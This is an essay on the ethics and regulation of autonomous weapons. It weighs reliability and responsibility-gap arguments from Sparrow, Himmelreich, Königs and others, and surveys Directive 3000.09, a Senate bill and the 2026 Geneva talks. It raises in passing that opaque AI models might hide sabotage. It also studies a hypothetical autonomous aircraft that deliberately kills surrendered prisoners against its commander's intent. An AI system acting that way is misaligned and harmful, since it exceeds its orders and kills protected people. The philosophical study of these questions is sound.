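The government also made an argument that counts against its own confidence in AI. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Judge*, quotes government lawyers as saying that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If that opacity can hide sabotage, it can probably hide many faults too, and the Pentagon would find it hard to show that a weapon built on such a model is safe.

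### What would remove the reliability objection

Suppose human crews wrongly attack civilians in 4 of every 1,000 engagements, and an autonomous weapon does so in 10. Other things being equal, the reliability objection is then decisive. If engineers reduce the weapon's rate to 2, the same reasoning favours the weapon, and an army that kept its human crews would have to justify the extra deaths. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government made a version of this argument, saying that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

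Amodei accepted this logic when he offered to help with the research. He also wrote that autonomous weapons lack the judgement of trained troops and need guardrails that do not exist yet, but engineers might supply both the judgement and the guardrails too. Someone who opposes the weapons only because they make too many mistakes has to support them, or at least stop objecting, once they make few enough.

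It is difficult to show that autonomous weapons make few enough errors. If a weapon got through 3,000 realistic trials without a wrongful attack, testers could be about 95% confident that its true rate was below one in 1,000, because a weapon with exactly that rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the trials have to resemble the war, and an enemy who learns how the weapon recognises targets will try to create conditions the trials didn't cover. Testers would also have to repeat the trials after a major software update. As with faster targeting, a lower error rate would not save civilians if it led the army to attack much more often.

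The objection may persist for a long time because of these difficulties, but they are all reasons to seek better evidence. None of them shows that delegating the decision to a machine would be wrong if the evidence were good.

### Matthias on machines that learn

The responsibility objection comes from a more general argument in Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias was writing about machines that learn, and most of his examples were civilian, such as a lift controller that learns how to serve a building. He began with how people ordinarily assign blame. If a worker ignores a machine's operating instructions and someone gets hurt, she is responsible. If she follows them and the machine doesn't behave as they describe, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, whoever is to blame knew enough about how the machine would behave, and had enough control over it, to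 have prevented the harm.

A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this arrangement. Its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict it or control it enough to deserve blame. The machine itself cannot deserve blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

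Matthias's premise about learning does not fit every modern system. A deployed Claude model is static, according to Lin's order. It does not change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Testers can therefore examine the same model that an army will use. They still can't predict everything it will do, because its developers did not write out the rules it follows and nobody can test every situation it will meet. Any responsibility gap for a static model would cover only the failures that reasonable testing would have missed, so it would be smaller than the gap Matthias described.

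### Sparrow's argument about killing in war

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft had a reason, which might be that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

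1. An army may fight only in ways that allow someone to be justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer would not be justly responsible for the aircraft's decision.
3. The commander who sent it would not be either.
4. Nor would the aircraft.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the second premise by considering two possibilities. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army becomes responsible if it uses the weapon anyway. Or the weapon may have made a choice that the programmers could neither foresee nor control, as one would expect of a system designed to make its own choices. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The premise is weaker if the programmers were careless or hid a known fault, but Sparrow's case does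 not depend on either.

The third premise matters most, because armies normally hold commanders responsible. A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that go astray, since she chose the target and knew that some shells miss. Sparrow accepts that an army could also hold her responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less her orders determine its choices. If she sent the aircraft to attack a tank column and it decided to kill prisoners, he thinks it would be unfair to blame her.

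Sparrow supports the fourth premise by connecting responsibility with punishment. An army can scrap or reprogram the aircraft, but doing so punishes the aircraft only if it can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be close to a moral person. The army would then have to worry about sending it to be destroyed and would lose one of its main reasons for using machines.

He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act outside the full control of the adults who send them but are too young to be fully responsible. The comparison suggests an objection to his argument, since people blame the adults who send children to fight, in part for what the children do.

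The first premise is about respect. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow holds that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons, which requires someone to take responsibility for killing them and be able to justify it. An army that kills people when nobody can answer for it treats their deaths as needing no justification. The premise also has a practical side. The laws of war constrain armies by holding people responsible for violations, so the ban on shooting prisoners loses much of its force if nobody can be guilty of breaking it.

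### Whether the commander can answer for the weapon

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the third premise. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander can deploy the weapon or hold it back, and she can be responsible because she is in command, even though she does not make the weapon's choices.

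The reply is most convincing when the commander knows the risk. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 2 of every 1,000 engagements, and she plans to use it in 500. She should expect one wrongful attack, and the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). She does not know who will die, but she knowingly accepts that someone probably will. If a safer plan would have achieved the same aim, it is fair to blame her for the deaths. If no safer plan existed and the aim was important enough, she can offer a justification, which at least partly meets Sparrow's demand that someone be able to justify the killing.

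This addresses blame directly but leaves two problems. If a soldier shoots prisoners against orders, he is the main culprit, and his commander answers for how she trained and supervised him. If an autonomous weapon kills the prisoners, the commander still bears her share of the responsibility, but there is no soldier to bear the rest. Giving her the soldier's share as well would blame her for a decision she did not make.

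The responsibility objection gets stronger as weapons become more reliable. A commander whose weapon fails in one out of 50 engagements should have expected trouble. If it fails in one out of a million, the failure probably has a cause that nobody thought to test for, and she has a good excuse. Better engineering therefore reduces wrongful deaths but makes it harder to find someone to blame for each one that still occurs. An army might gladly accept that trade, but it means that making weapons more reliable does not answer the objection.

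Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough rank, such as a senior officer, could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the victims someone who owes them an answer, and give the officer a strong motive to refuse a bad weapon. It is less clear whether blaming her would be fair. Her promise can oblige her to resign or accept a penalty, but it cannot make her guilty of something she had no way to foresee. If her career depends on signing, she may still be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she could not control, even though she agreed to it.

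### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, some of which can extend to machines. People can demand an explanation from a system, object to what it did, correct it and restrict its use. Participants in the bail experiments seemed ready to do this, since they expected an AI to justify its decisions as much as a human judge.

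The practices Tigard describes are useful, and an army should ground a weapon that has killed prisoners. But these practices mostly protect future prisoners. A software update does not give a relative of the dead the admission of wrongdoing they demand. Tigard's reply addresses blame only by broadening it to include responses that no one has to deserve.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that defenders of the idea of responsibility gaps have not clearly explained when the gaps arise or why people should fear them. The question of when they arise is a serious challenge. If using the weapon was reckless, whoever chose to use it is to blame. If using it was reasonable, the deaths resemble other accidents that nobody deserves blame for. When an artillery shell with an undetectable manufacturing fault lands on a village, few people conclude that artillery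 is forbidden because nobody is to blame.

Sparrow can answer that the faulty shell did not decide anything, whereas the aircraft selected the prisoners as targets and had a reason for killing them, which looks much more like a crime than an accident. This answer works only if the weapon decides in a morally meaningful sense. If it just follows a complicated procedure that nobody fully understands, the shell is a fair comparison. Sparrow needs a machine with enough agency that its choices are not the commander's, but too little to be blamed for them itself. Some future weapon might fit that description, but a drone trained to recognise tanks probably does not.

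Königs also denies that responsibility gaps would be as harmful as critics fear, either in their consequences or to justice in war. One fear is that people who expect no blame may take fewer precautions. Fines, dismissals and lost contracts could still give officials and companies a reason to be careful. It is harder to show the dead the respect they are owed through such penalties, but a public explanation from whoever authorised the weapon would offer some of it, even if that person had done nothing wrong.

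John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option leaves a serious moral cost. Whoever makes such a choice may carry guilt for the rest of their life, and letting a machine make it could spare them. A plausible example is an air-defence officer who has one interceptor left and must choose which of two hospitals to save from incoming missiles. Agonising over the choice would do no good, and the machine would be faster.

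Danaher accepts that delegation leaves nobody to blame in such cases, but he denies that this is always bad. His argument is much less persuasive for a decision to attack, because an officer can often hold fire, and her dread of killing the wrong people is one of the things that makes her check the target. Susienka would add that the people she might kill are owed a decision made by someone who feels its gravity. An army that welcomed having nobody to blame, for its soldiers' sake, would be protecting them at the expense of the people it attacks.

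### What liability can repair

A state can pay compensation for a wrongful attack even if nobody deserves blame for it. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a state that breaks the laws of war may have to pay compensation, and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. An autonomous weapon could harm civilians without anyone breaking those laws, for example if it failed and no one had intended or recklessly risked the failure. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should also be liable for serious harm in such cases. Legislators could make manufacturers liable in a similar way, since they know most about how the weapon works and could include the expected cost of compensation in its price.

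Such rules can give victims money for a prosthetic leg or a new house, and they give whoever must pay a reason to make the weapon safer. But they address compensation, and Sparrow's argument is about blame. A government can pay a family while insisting that nobody did anything wrong, much as an insurer pays after a storm. The payment may even make it easier to avoid asking who was at fault.

Liability would also address blame if a state or a company can itself deserve it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that well-organised groups can be agents, with beliefs and decisions that are not simply those of their members. On that view, an air force that bought a weapon, ignored the test results and sent it to war could be blameworthy even if each official made only a small and excusable mistake. This is an attractive way to handle failures spread across many people, as at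 Minab. But a group cannot feel remorse in any obvious sense, and the penalty falls on taxpayers or shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Blaming the group also doesn't help when the organisation did everything it reasonably could.

### How the rules combine the grounds

American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets standards for testing and for how well staff understand the weapon. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put much of this into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty, and Anews reports what it asked states in November to prohibit. The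 table sorts the main demands by the ground each primarily serves.

| | Accuracy | Trustworthy reasoning | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt; few failures, with limited effects | Technology and data that relevant staff can audit and explain | Appropriate levels of human judgment; staff remain responsible for the use of AI |
| Senate bill | Testing criteria in law; a record of failures and near misses | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target | "Ultimate human responsibility"; operators able to intervene or stop the weapon |
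| Red Cross position | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | | A ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people; human control over the use of force |

The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could satisfy the directive by sending a fully autonomous weapon into a defined area for two hours, without approving each attack. Himmelreich's reply relies on the same decision to send the weapon, so the directive preserves a person to blame only to the extent that his reply succeeds.

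The reliability rules also limit the damage from a mistake and make it fairer to hold the commander responsible. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator, so she knows what she is risking.

Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack, if they target objects and not people. In these cases, people have the least time to make a judgement, and a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

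The Senate bill goes further in giving operators the means to be responsible, as it would require human supervision, ways to end an attack and a manual fallback. Taken strictly, these requirements conflict with a main military reason for full autonomy, which is to let weapons work where an enemy has cut communications. The bill nevertheless urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. Its phrase "ultimate human responsibility" could assign blame to a commander who has lost contact with the weapon. The bill would also give the Pentagon's testing office more work, although the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

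One provision of the bill forbids using AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, however reliable the system proves in tests. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress. Trump also ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

The Red Cross combines the two objections, and better technology would answer only part of its case. It contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Predictability matters for both accuracy and blame, since a commander can answer only for what she could have foreseen. A ban on unpredictable weapons would cover fewer of them as engineers made them more predictable. But the proposed ban on weapons that directly target people would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier, because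 the Red Cross holds that humans should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

States considered these demands in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on one. When the conference ended on November 21, countries had agreed only to spend two more years working out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

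The new mandate lets a group of government experts draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the result in 2028. No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, however, and in October 163 states had already voted in one of its committees to back a call for treaty negotiations.
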